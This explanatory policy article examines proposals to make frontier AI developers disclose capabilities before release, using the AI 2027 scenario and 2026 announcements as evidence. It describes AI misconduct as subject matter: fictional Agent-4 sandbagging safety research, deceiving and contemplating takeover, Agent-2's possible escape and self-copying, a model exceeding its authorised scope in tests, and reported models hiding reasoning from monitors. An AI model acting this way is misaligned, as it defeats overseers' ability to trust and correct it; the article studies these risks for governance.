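# Mandatory disclosure of frontier AI capabilities before public release

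## What is a capability disclosure rule?

A capability disclosure rule would require frontier AI developers to report when one of their models reaches a defined level of ability, whether or not they have released it. Frontier developers are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Governments, outside researchers and the public mostly learn what a new model can do when it is released. Supporters of a rule want them to learn sooner, especially when a model can do AI research, because its developer could use it to build a stronger model before anyone outside the company knew about either.

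### From training to release

A developer first trains a very large neural network by adjusting its internal values until it predicts text and other data well, a computation that can run for months on many thousands of chips. It then trains the model further on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers. Nobody programs the resulting abilities directly, so the developer has to test for them. Staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, give both unfinished and final versions of the model tasks in areas such as programming, biology and hacking. The next stage is internal deployment, when employees start using the model in their own work, often while testing continues. Finally, the developer releases the model to customers through an app or a programming interface, normally with a system card, a document in which the developer describes the model's tests and risks.

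Until release, the model sits on the developer's own computers and only employees see the test results, though even they may see little. The proposal below has two main authors, who discussed this in late 2024 on *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host remarked that staff seemed to hear of projects only as they neared launch. One guest, who had worked at OpenAI, agreed, and the other had the impression that the companies were becoming more compartmentalized.

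Estimates of how long an ability stays hidden are guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated that a frontier ability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced, but he offered no data. The figure appears in the AI Futures Project's April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. (By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he means an AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.) A more recent guess by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, suggests a shorter lead. He used a chart of OpenAI's daily AI spending per researcher, which rises from about 160 dollars in July 2026 to roughly 600 by late August. His best guess was that staff gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released it by the time he wrote, on September 6, so if he is right, employees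 had it about six weeks before everyone else. Both guesses could be right, since a model may show an ability well before the whole staff gets to use it.

Developers sometimes disclose a model's capabilities voluntarily before releasing it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but held it back from general release because, it said, the model was too good at hacking. A capability disclosure rule would make this kind of disclosure mandatory.

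Under a capability disclosure rule, a developer would have to report capability milestones, which are defined levels of ability that a model either has or has not reached. One example is the ability to guide someone with no scientific training through making a biological weapon. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Anthropic and OpenAI were warning in 2025 that models were "on the cusp" of this milestone. Developers write these milestones into safety frameworks, published documents in which a company sets capability thresholds and commits to certain steps when a model reaches them. For example, the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level.

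Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of building better AI systems. For example, on the day it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI announced that its researchers had already used the model to monitor and debug its own training run. They had also used early versions to improve the training and support the deployment of later ones. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes the announcement.

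### The Kokotajlo and Ball proposal

*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), an essay by Kokotajlo and Ball published in TIME in October 2024, proposes that the public be told when a developer first observes that a model has reached a novel and major capability, "as measured by the lab's own safety plan". The developer would disclose only that the capability exists, not the data, training method, or model design behind it. The US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could publish the notice without naming the company.

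On the podcast, Ball gave the example of Anthropic, whose models were at AI Safety Level 2 at the time. If the company saw a model reach Level 3 and was "really convinced of it", a mechanism would let it inform the public and the US government that a developer had reached that level. The notice would give little detail and leave out the method, but people would know to expect the abilities associated with that level soon. Ball added that developers would also have to publish safety plans, which not all of them had done. Otherwise, a company with no thresholds would never have anything to report.

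The proposal leaves some details unsettled. In the essay, the duty starts when the developer "first observes" the capability, but in Ball's spoken version it starts once the company is convinced. Weeks of repeated testing could separate the two. The notice may also be less anonymous than it looks. Of the four companies the essay names at the leading edge, only Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, so a notice in those terms would identify it. An institute that wanted to keep the company anonymous would have to translate each developer's thresholds into a common vocabulary.

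Kokotajlo and Ball proposed three other measures alongside the notice. Developers would publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow. They would also publish their safety cases (their reasons for thinking that a model will not cause a catastrophe), with sensitive parts removed, and accept legal protection for employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks. Governments could impose any of the four measures, or companies could adopt them voluntarily, so the original proposal was not strictly for a mandate, although both men were willing to see it become one.

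### Two authors who disagreed

Kokotajlo and Ball were an unlikely pair. Kokotajlo had spent about two years at OpenAI, mostly on forecasting and policy, and left in April 2024 after losing hope that the company would handle AGI responsibly. He risked losing his equity by refusing to sign exit papers that would have barred him from criticising the company, but he later got to keep it. By October he was running the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that later published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and a prominent critic of SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Kokotajlo supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024, and the TIME essay came out about two weeks later, while the two still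 disagreed about the bill.

Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on disclosure for different reasons. Ball doubted that anyone could write good rules for the next few years and favoured something close to self-governance, but he thought policy could improve the information everybody acts on, and so their incentives. Kokotajlo wanted the government to take decisions away from the companies. He thought disclosure would educate the public and officials, so that stronger regulation could follow and be more competent. He said that if he could make only one thing compulsory, it would be this package.

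Kokotajlo and Ball also disagreed about the companies. Kokotajlo expected people racing for the market to talk themselves into taking too much risk, and he wanted arguments he had heard in OpenAI's cafeteria to happen in public. Ball thought the developers were "pretty responsible actors", but he conceded that his hunch about a company's culture should not settle how society deals with it, which is the point that matters for a disclosure rule. Both feared that a small group in industry and government would have very powerful AI to itself.

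They agreed only in part when the host asked whether outsiders should go into the companies and check. Kokotajlo said yes without reservation. Ball was open to outside checks but expected government to do them badly, and preferred private institutions similar to insurers or METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### What they have said since

Kokotajlo has become more committed to openness. In the April 2025 essay he wrote that he used to think announcing AGI milestones would make rivals speed up, but had changed his mind because they would be racing about as hard as they could anyway. He again endorsed the proposals he had made with Ball and added stronger ones. For instance, a developer might promise to keep a public table of its best internal results, including those of unreleased models, once a model reached a certain score on named benchmarks. That ties the duty to a test score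 instead of the developer's judgement that something major has happened. He said he was not confident in any particular set of policies. His group's later *AI 2040 transparency plan* also addresses who may watch experiments and training runs as they happen.

Ball's thinking has moved towards verification. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. That approach would suit a disclosure rule, because a duty on the company could apply before it has a product. After working in the White House, where he helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Ball turned to automated AI research. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, he wrote that it was unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event and would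 take place "almost entirely behind closed doors". The secrecy is an argument for a disclosure rule, but the lack of a single event makes it difficult to define a milestone that would trigger disclosure.

In Part II, a week later, Ball opposed detailed safety standards but also objected to relying on unverified disclosures from developers. He compared this to a law that required Walmart to report its income but never had an auditor check the books, and he argued that such disclosures would earn little trust. He saw AI in much the same position because California and New York had passed laws on safety frameworks with no mechanism for proactively checking that companies follow them. He proposed private verification bodies under federal oversight, which could also report to the government on how automated AI research affects jobs, competition and national security. A member of the AI Futures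 Project broadly agreed in a reply below the essay, but raised a concern about timing. The group believed that the AI systems of early 2026 sped up AI research by less than 50 percent overall, and that the dramatic acceleration would come at around full automation. If that is right, a rule triggered by the first sign of AI helping with research would take effect long before the event its supporters most worry about.

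Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* restated his middle position in April 2026, after the Mythos announcement, rejecting both a licensing agency and a free-for-all. Two months later OpenAI hired him. He was to start on July 6, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), a notice from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he then worked. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described the job as shaping the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. Ball, who co-wrote the proposal, now works for a company that it would bind. The job does not weaken his published arguments for openness, which predate it, but readers may want to know which of his statements came before it and which came after.

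### Neighbouring rules

Several existing or proposed duties look similar to capability disclosure and would leave its main case uncovered.

Incident reporting begins when something goes wrong, such as a model escaping its controls or contributing to serious harm. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it among the requirements that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for frontier AI. A capability notice depends on what a model can do, so it can be required even when nothing has gone wrong. If a model became able to do a skilled researcher's work and did it safely, its developer would have to file a notice but not an incident report.

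Pre-release testing lets officials examine a model shortly before the developer sells it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for government access up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that nothing obliges the group to disclose how it assesses models and that the White House intends to keep the framework secret, so the public may learn nothing from the tests. The access period is also counted back from the release date, which does not exist if a developer keeps its best model for its own research.

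System cards reach the public, but late. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues for mandatory cards and published safety frameworks partly because they would help policymakers judge whether more regulation is needed, which is close to Kokotajlo's reasoning. But the detailed version of Anthropic's proposal would require the card when a company deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one. The newsletter Transformer noted in 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results and that OpenAI had issued no card for GPT-4.1. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public deserved disclosure "closer in time to when the capabilities are noticed".

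A more recent framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would have companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, instead of what those models can do (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### The five parts of a rule

Turning the 2024 paragraph into a statute, or into a company commitment whose breach would be visible, requires specifying five things.

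1. The trigger, meaning the event that creates the duty. Kokotajlo and Ball chose the developer's first observation of a major capability under its own safety plan, which leaves the developer to define "major". A test score or a share of automated research work would be alternatives.
2. The content of the report. Theirs is close to the minimum, the bare fact that a model has the capability. A fuller report could include test results, or what the developer is using the model for.
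3. The deadline. The essay sets none. Without a number of days, and a clear event from which to count them, a developer could keep testing until release and still claim to have complied.
4. The recipient. The essay names the public, with a government institute as a possible go-between. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the summary of a paper by Noam Kolt and colleagues, considers reports of safety-critical information to government, to other companies and to civil society, and a rule could give each of them a different amount.
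5. The check, or how anyone would find out that a report was missing. In 2024 Ball relied on whistleblowers, because the scheme had no government audits, and he described this as a bet that enough of the roughly 250 people who matter most at these companies would come forward if they had to.

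## Why do the authors of AI 2027 want one?

Kokotajlo's group presented much of its case for disclosure as a story. In April 2025 he, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain until its AI is better than people at everything. They invented the company to avoid singling out a real one, and placed its rivals three to nine months behind it. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The plot depends on secrecy, because most of what goes wrong happens inside the company while the public is using older models.

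### OpenBrain's models and who knows about them

OpenBrain wants AI to speed up its research. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a progress multiplier, which compares how fast the company improves its algorithms (its methods for building and training models) with and without help from AI. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without that help.

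| Model | OpenBrain has it | Progress multiplier | What US officials know | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 in early 2026, 2 by January 2027 | OpenBrain's assurance that it will refuse malicious requests | Release in early 2026, and a cheaper version late that year |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | About 50 officials know its full abilities; OpenBrain briefs three agencies in February | Nothing; still unreleased in May |
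| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 in March, 10 in June | The President and his advisers have seen an early version by May | A smaller version, Agent-3-mini, in July |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | No briefing in the story before the leak | A press leak in October |

In AI 2027, the public is never far behind OpenBrain's best models until the end of 2026. OpenBrain uses Agent-1 internally for some months, then releases it because several rivals now sell models as good as its older one. In January 2027, its safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model. It also wants Agent-2 for its own research, and further training is still improving the model quickly. OpenBrain tells the public nothing about Agent-2, whereas Anthropic announced that Mythos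 existed when it held that model back in 2026.

OpenBrain does tell the government what Agent-2 can do. About 200 of its employees know, as do about 50 officials from the White House, the Defense and Energy Departments, the AI Safety Institute and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Chinese spies know too. In February the company briefs the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute. It wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, the only body able to stop it, and officials might find out anyway. AI 2027 explains in a note that Congress and the courts could not stop the company because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

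Officials respond mainly to Agent-2's hacking ability, which the Defense Department sees as a critical military advantage. The President considers options up to nationalising the company but settles for extra security requirements in its defence contract. These requirements come too late to stop China stealing the model that month.

In AI 2027's scenario, US allies know less than officials in Washington. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it defined deployment as release outside the company. By May, Agent-3 is doing the company's coding, and British officials have seen neither of the newest models.

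In July, rivals release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators get it a week before release. One retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds it frighteningly good at instructing amateurs in how to design them.

Agent-4 arrives in September, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it. It is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Agent-3, which helps monitor it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety research, as though the copies had been putting effort into sabotaging that work. Tools that read a model's internal activity also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. OpenBrain's safety researchers write an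 internal memo asking for Agent-4 to be shelved. Executives hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. AI 2027 does not identify the whistleblower. In May, OpenBrain had already sidelined or fired some staff sympathetic to AI safety because it feared such a leak. After the story runs, Congress sends subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and OpenBrain executives.

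### The argument behind the plot

AI 2027 argues that a company that wants faster research will train its models to do research, so its newest model will be furthest ahead of the public one in that area. It notes that safety researchers have long worried about this ability, mainly about its use inside companies, but OpenBrain cites the danger as a reason not to inform the public.

Companies may also have less and less reason to release their best model, because every copy that serves customers uses chips that could be running experiments. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini instead of Agent-3 partly because the smaller model uses little enough compute not to interfere with internal work.

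Even if the delay before release stays the same, the public falls further behind as research speeds up. The authors attribute about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and the multiplier *m* speeds up only the first half. Total progress then runs at about (1 + *m*)/2 times its normal pace. If the public learns of a model *L* months late, it has missed roughly *L* × (1 + *m*)/2 months' worth of ordinary progress. Take a delay of six months, the middle of Kokotajlo's estimate of how long abilities stay hidden:

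- With no help from AI, the public is six months behind.
- At a multiplier of 4, it is 15 months behind.
- At a multiplier of 10, it is 33 months behind.

This calculation is crude because it holds the multiplier constant during the delay, while the authors expect diminishing returns at very high speeds. But it explains why they think oversight based on released models fails when it matters most. The evaluators who test Agent-3-mini in July see a weakened version of a system OpenBrain has used since March.

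The last part of the argument is that secrecy leaves too few people to make decisions. In the scenario, about 250 people know what is happening in early 2027, and only 10 of the 200 at OpenBrain are alignment researchers, the specialists who might notice that a model's goals have gone wrong. Those 250 people, or the few of them in charge, also control an enormous workforce of AIs that nobody outside can see. The AI Futures Project's essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* names both dangers in its subtitle, loss of control and concentration of power. Its essay *What you can do about AI 2027* sets a goal of logging everything that a chief executive or a president asks of the AIs and making the models' instructions public, so that neither leader could use the AIs to seize power.

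### Versions that do not need the story

Kokotajlo kept the secrecy essay in draft for about a year before publishing it, so his argument is older than the published scenario. It assumes only that there is, as the AI Futures Project puts it, "a good chance" of someone training AGI before 2030, and that the company would by default do so quietly. He compares the result to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He has since told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Chinese theft of a leading American model is "quite plausible". If he is right, secrecy keeps a country's own voters and legislators in the dark much more than its main rival.

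*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a more cautious case that doesn't depend on a forecast of superhuman AI next year. It argues that the research community sees and understands AI systems least when companies use them only internally. The report acknowledges that its authors know little about how companies use such systems, and treats this as a problem for governance. That lack of knowledge supports a duty to report, but it also means that nobody outside the companies can yet show how large or dangerous the gap between internal and public systems is.

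The two kinds of use differ mainly in feedback. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a public product misbehaves, people notice and the company often fixes it. Internal use produces no such signals, although it shapes the products the company will sell later. This looks well supported, and it would justify some reporting even if AI research never sped up. The claim that the gap will widen is much less certain because it depends on the multiplier.

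A reader of *speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that a sudden hidden jump in ability was likely and expected heavy competition in the field. In *AI 2027*, competition limits secrecy but does not end it. Rivals' products twice push OpenBrain into releasing something, but the second release is a weaker version. Real delays may also be much shorter than six months for now, if Willison's six-week guess about GPT-6 Astra is right.

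### Would a rule have helped in the story?

A more basic objection is that a story is not evidence for the assumptions its authors put into it. They assumed that OpenBrain would hide Agent-2, and a reader who finds the plot vivid may forget that. The authors concede much of this. They describe their task as impossible, call the plot one of many possible futures, and consider everything after 2026 much less grounded than what comes before. They defend the format because it forces them to be concrete, which lets others check their predictions later, and they offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

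They gave a second defence in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). They argue that many proposals for handling AGI fail once someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes things better. This is a modest and sensible use for fiction, and the same test can be applied to their own proposal.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a law requiring OpenBrain to report Agent-2 only to the executive branch in January 2027 would have changed very little. OpenBrain told the White House, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute anyway, and they responded by tightening security and moving AI from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A report to government would have mattered only if it reached people who didn't already know. Congress learns about Agent-4 from a newspaper, and in May most officials still underestimate the pace of progress. A legal duty would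 also have been harder to withdraw than a voluntary report that OpenBrain made to win the President's goodwill.

A public notice does better on timing. If OpenBrain's safety framework had counted a model's ability to copy itself as a major threshold, the notice that Kokotajlo and Ball proposed in 2024 would have told the public about Agent-2 in January, six months before the AGI announcement and nine before the leak. It is less clear that people would have acted on it. The July announcement is the closest thing in the story to a capability notice, and it doesn't slow anything down. Public debate is confused, and rivals' calls for regulation fail because the President already backs OpenBrain. The leaked memo does move Congress, but it includes a suspicion about Agent-4's goals that a statement of capabilities alone would have left out. Two other measures in the 2024 proposal, publishing safety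 cases and protecting whistleblowers, come closer to covering such suspicions.

Publicity does not determine the ending either, because the leak happens before the story splits in two. In one ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of immense public pressure and its own fear of misalignment. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its alignment expertise, and they catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Most of the American public supports negotiating a pause with China, but the President refuses, and by the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last chance to keep control of AI.

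In AI 2027, publicity gives the cautious side a chance it would not otherwise have had, but the chance comes very late and does not guarantee a good outcome. Earlier notice might have improved the odds by giving Congress and outside researchers most of a year to prepare, which fits Kokotajlo's hope that disclosure would educate officials before they had to regulate. AI 2027 does not recommend even the better ending, which Kokotajlo called a "terrifying path" in the interview with Rodriguez. In that ending, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AIs, and the Vice President avoids the details when voters ask who is in charge.

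The AI Futures Project ranks its advice to real companies in the same order. It first wants them to coordinate with each other and with governments to stop the race. If that fails, it wants them to invest in planning and transparency, because it expects company leaders to face high-stakes decisions with limited evidence and too little time.

### Where the forecasts stand

The authors never expected events to follow the story's dates exactly. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians (the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving) were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, the step Agent-3 reaches in March 2027, was 2030. In July 2025 the group moved its median for that step a year and a half later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November the group wrote in a note added to the scenario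 that nobody on the team knew when AGI would arrive.

The evidence in 2026 was mixed. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50 percent faster by early 2026, but the group did not think real AI systems had reached that speed-up. In April, Kokotajlo and two colleagues published their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Its subtitle reminds readers that they had promised to update "in both directions", which suggests that some dates had moved closer again. They estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. This is close to the four-month figure cited in the scenario, although the scenario's dates also assume that the doubling keeps getting faster.

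Alexander judged AI 2027 favorably in July 2026, crediting it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* with predicting that coding agents would take over quickly in early 2026. He is one of its authors, though, and its boldest predictions are about events still to come. The date in the title of the group's latest project, AI 2040, is a goal rather than a forecast. The group wants to delay superintelligence until then, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

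The case for disclosure depends more on how fast AI improves than on when superintelligence arrives. *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that Larsen founded, reasonably argues that the United States should address the risks now whether superintelligence is one year away or ten. In *AI 2027*, the leap from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats everyone at everything takes a year, but its authors think it could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. Five months of that year separate the superhuman coder from an AI that matches the best human researchers, so a six-month delay in disclosure would hide the whole step. If progress were five times slower, the step would take about two years, and the public would learn of the first system with most of that time left. If it were five times faster, the step would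 take a month, and even a prompt report might arrive after the company had moved on to the next model.

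## What have developers announced before release by choice?

Developers sometimes announce a model months before releasing it. OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model in December 2024 and released it the following April. Anthropic announced Mythos in 2026 but declined to release it generally. If companies reliably made such announcements without being required to, a disclosure rule would add little.

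### The cases so far

The table lists the main cases since late 2024. The last column shows how much notice the public received, measured from a company's first public statement about a model to the model's first release. A disclosure rule would shorten the earlier period between a company discovering an ability and telling anyone about it. The table has little information about that period because, in most rows, the announcement is also the earliest evidence that the model existed.

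| Model | Company had it by | When it spoke, and to whom | Release | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | December 20, 2024 | December 20, 2024, to the public | April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | July 19, 2025 | July 19, 2025, to the public | None under its own name | Open-ended |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | April 2026, to the public | Chosen partners only, as of June 2, 2026 | Over a month, and still running on June 2 |
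| OpenAI's long-horizon model | July 20, 2026 | July 20, 2026, to the public | Unreleased when OpenAI spoke | Unknown |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | August 7, 2026 (late July, on Willison's guess) | August 7 and September 1, 2026, to the public | September 3, 2026, to selected customers first | 27 days |
| OpenAI's model behind the mathematics papers | September 2026 | September and October 6, 2026, to the public | Still unreleased on November 24 | At least seven weeks |
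| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28, 2026 | A newspaper reported it on September 28; OpenAI discussed it in a document of November 18 | Shelved; OpenAI had planned an October release | No release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | Before November 5, 2026 | November 5, 2026, to the public | November 5, 2026, to vetted customers | None |
| OpenAI's model after GPT-6.2 | November 22, 2026 | November 22, 2026, to the public | Unreleased when OpenAI spoke | Open-ended |
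| Anthropic's research version of Claude | November 24, 2026 | By November 24, 2026, through a published proof | Unreleased on November 24 | Open-ended |

Two rows of the table suggest how long developers had a model before announcing it. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, so Anthropic had it for at least part of that month before the April announcement. If Willison is right that OpenAI's staff got Astra in late July, the company spoke publicly about it within about two weeks. Both intervals look shorter than Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months, but they are minimums, and a model that its developer never mentioned would not be in the table.

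### Announcements of achievement

OpenAI presented o3 as a research result. Its main evidence was a score of 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that earlier models had mostly failed. The model used a great deal of computing power to reach that score. On the same day, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to test the model before release, so the four months of notice had some practical use. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in April 2025 that the o3 customers received was a different model from the one it had tested in December. The announced score was therefore not a measurement of the released model.

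In July 2025, within days of the International Mathematical Olympiad, an OpenAI researcher wrote on X that an experimental model had solved five of the contest's six problems, enough for a gold medal. He said the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. He gave no score against a safety threshold.

By autumn 2026 the results were much larger. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs, and cautioned that the unchecked ones could contain errors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later described answers to old questions arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture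 about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years, with help from a research version of Claude. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean had formally verified the proof, and noted that verifying one piece of mathematics does not show whether the model is safe for other uses.

Announcements like these provide some of the information a capability notice would. Anyone who reads the proofs learns that a company has a model well beyond the public ones, at least in mathematics, but not what else the model can do or whether the company is using it to build the next one.

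### Warnings

Anthropic's Mythos announcement was the clearest case of a developer emphasising a model's dangers. The company gave the model only to a small group of partners. Fortune (2026) described them as including big technology companies and banks, and reported on June 2 that Anthropic had just added another 150 organisations. Restricting access this way gives defenders time to fix weaknesses, but it also lets a private company decide which banks can use the model to find theirs.

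On July 20, OpenAI disclosed an unreleased model built for long-horizon work, meaning tasks that take many steps. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and it paused internal Astra work that did not meet tighter controls. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in a post titled *Path to Astra* and began releasing the model two days later.

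This is very close to the notice that Kokotajlo and Ball proposed in 2024, though they left open when the duty to give it should begin. A duty that began at the first serious suspicion would have given 27 days' notice of Astra's release, compared with two days if it began only when OpenAI was convinced.

The tone changed on release day. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented Astra as the beginning of the "AGI era", and that its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". By September 22, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* was describing Astra as the most intelligent and aligned model in the world. All of these statements could be true together, but a reader who followed only the product announcements would have seen Astra presented as a triumph.

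GPT-6.1 Astra is only partly a case of voluntary announcement, because the Wall Street Journal broke the news. It reported on September 28 that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The next day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it advertised as nearly as intelligent as Astra. In a safety document on November 18, a day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame. A rule about capabilities alone might not have covered this case, since the problem was how the model behaved.

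OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, a Critical rating and released it to a few vetted customers on the same day, November 5. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said the model had found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity, and had helped write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures measure the danger but also help sell the model, so it can be hard to separate the warning from the advertising. Mozilla had already begun issuing fixes, so it must have heard about the flaws before the public heard about the model.

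### OpenAI publishes its internal figures

The most unusual disclosure came on November 22, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict text after their initial training and before any further training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity.

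| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Further abilities, which OpenAI says it cannot predict and may not be testing for |

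The figures cover an internal model that OpenAI had not released. Pachocki wrote that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wanted developers to agree on limits that none would cross until they could monitor their models well enough.

OpenAI's perplexity disclosure is the closest thing in the record to the public table of internal results that Kokotajlo asked for in 2025, and he thanked OpenAI for it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, collected other reactions, including that of Ajeya Cotra of METR, who hoped other companies would follow. Microsoft did, reporting 0.819 for its own model, MAI-2 Base, which it put in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible only because Microsoft splits text into tokens the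 same way and had access to OpenAI's test set, so other companies could not simply add their own results.

Perplexity is a seriously incomplete measure of progress. OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the company's progress in that period, including o3, came from training after the prediction stage.

### Timing, selection and motive

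Companies chose moments that suited them. OpenAI announced its mathematics news after a contest or a set of finished proofs, and Astra's rating was confirmed two days before its release. The August 7 warning is the best counterexample, since OpenAI gave it while still unsure, even though this somewhat disrupted its schedule.

Developers were also selective about which abilities they announced, mainly mathematics and hacking. Outsiders can admire and check mathematical results, and hacking abilities create an obvious need to warn the people who maintain software. Supporters of a disclosure rule worry most about automated AI research, but developers have described it mainly through figures and general statements about how much of the work AI now does. On September 9, when Astra had already begun to reach customers, OpenAI said that its agents could perform some tasks that would take a skilled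 researcher several days. Outsiders can't tell from that statement when its models first became able to do so.

Motives are harder to judge, because saying that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises its abilities, which can attract investors and customers. But a mixed motive doesn't make the information false. Even if Anthropic hoped that Mythos would impress customers, banks still got time to prepare. Self-interest, however, only leads companies to share news that benefits them. OpenAI acted against at least part of its commercial interest on the perplexity figures, which is evidence that companies can do so.

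Leaks suggest that the announcements leave out a lot. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources were anonymous, and the companies did not address each claim in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. Still, the public learned about the general state of both companies' internal models from employees talking to a reporter, much as it learns about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

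### What the companies have promised

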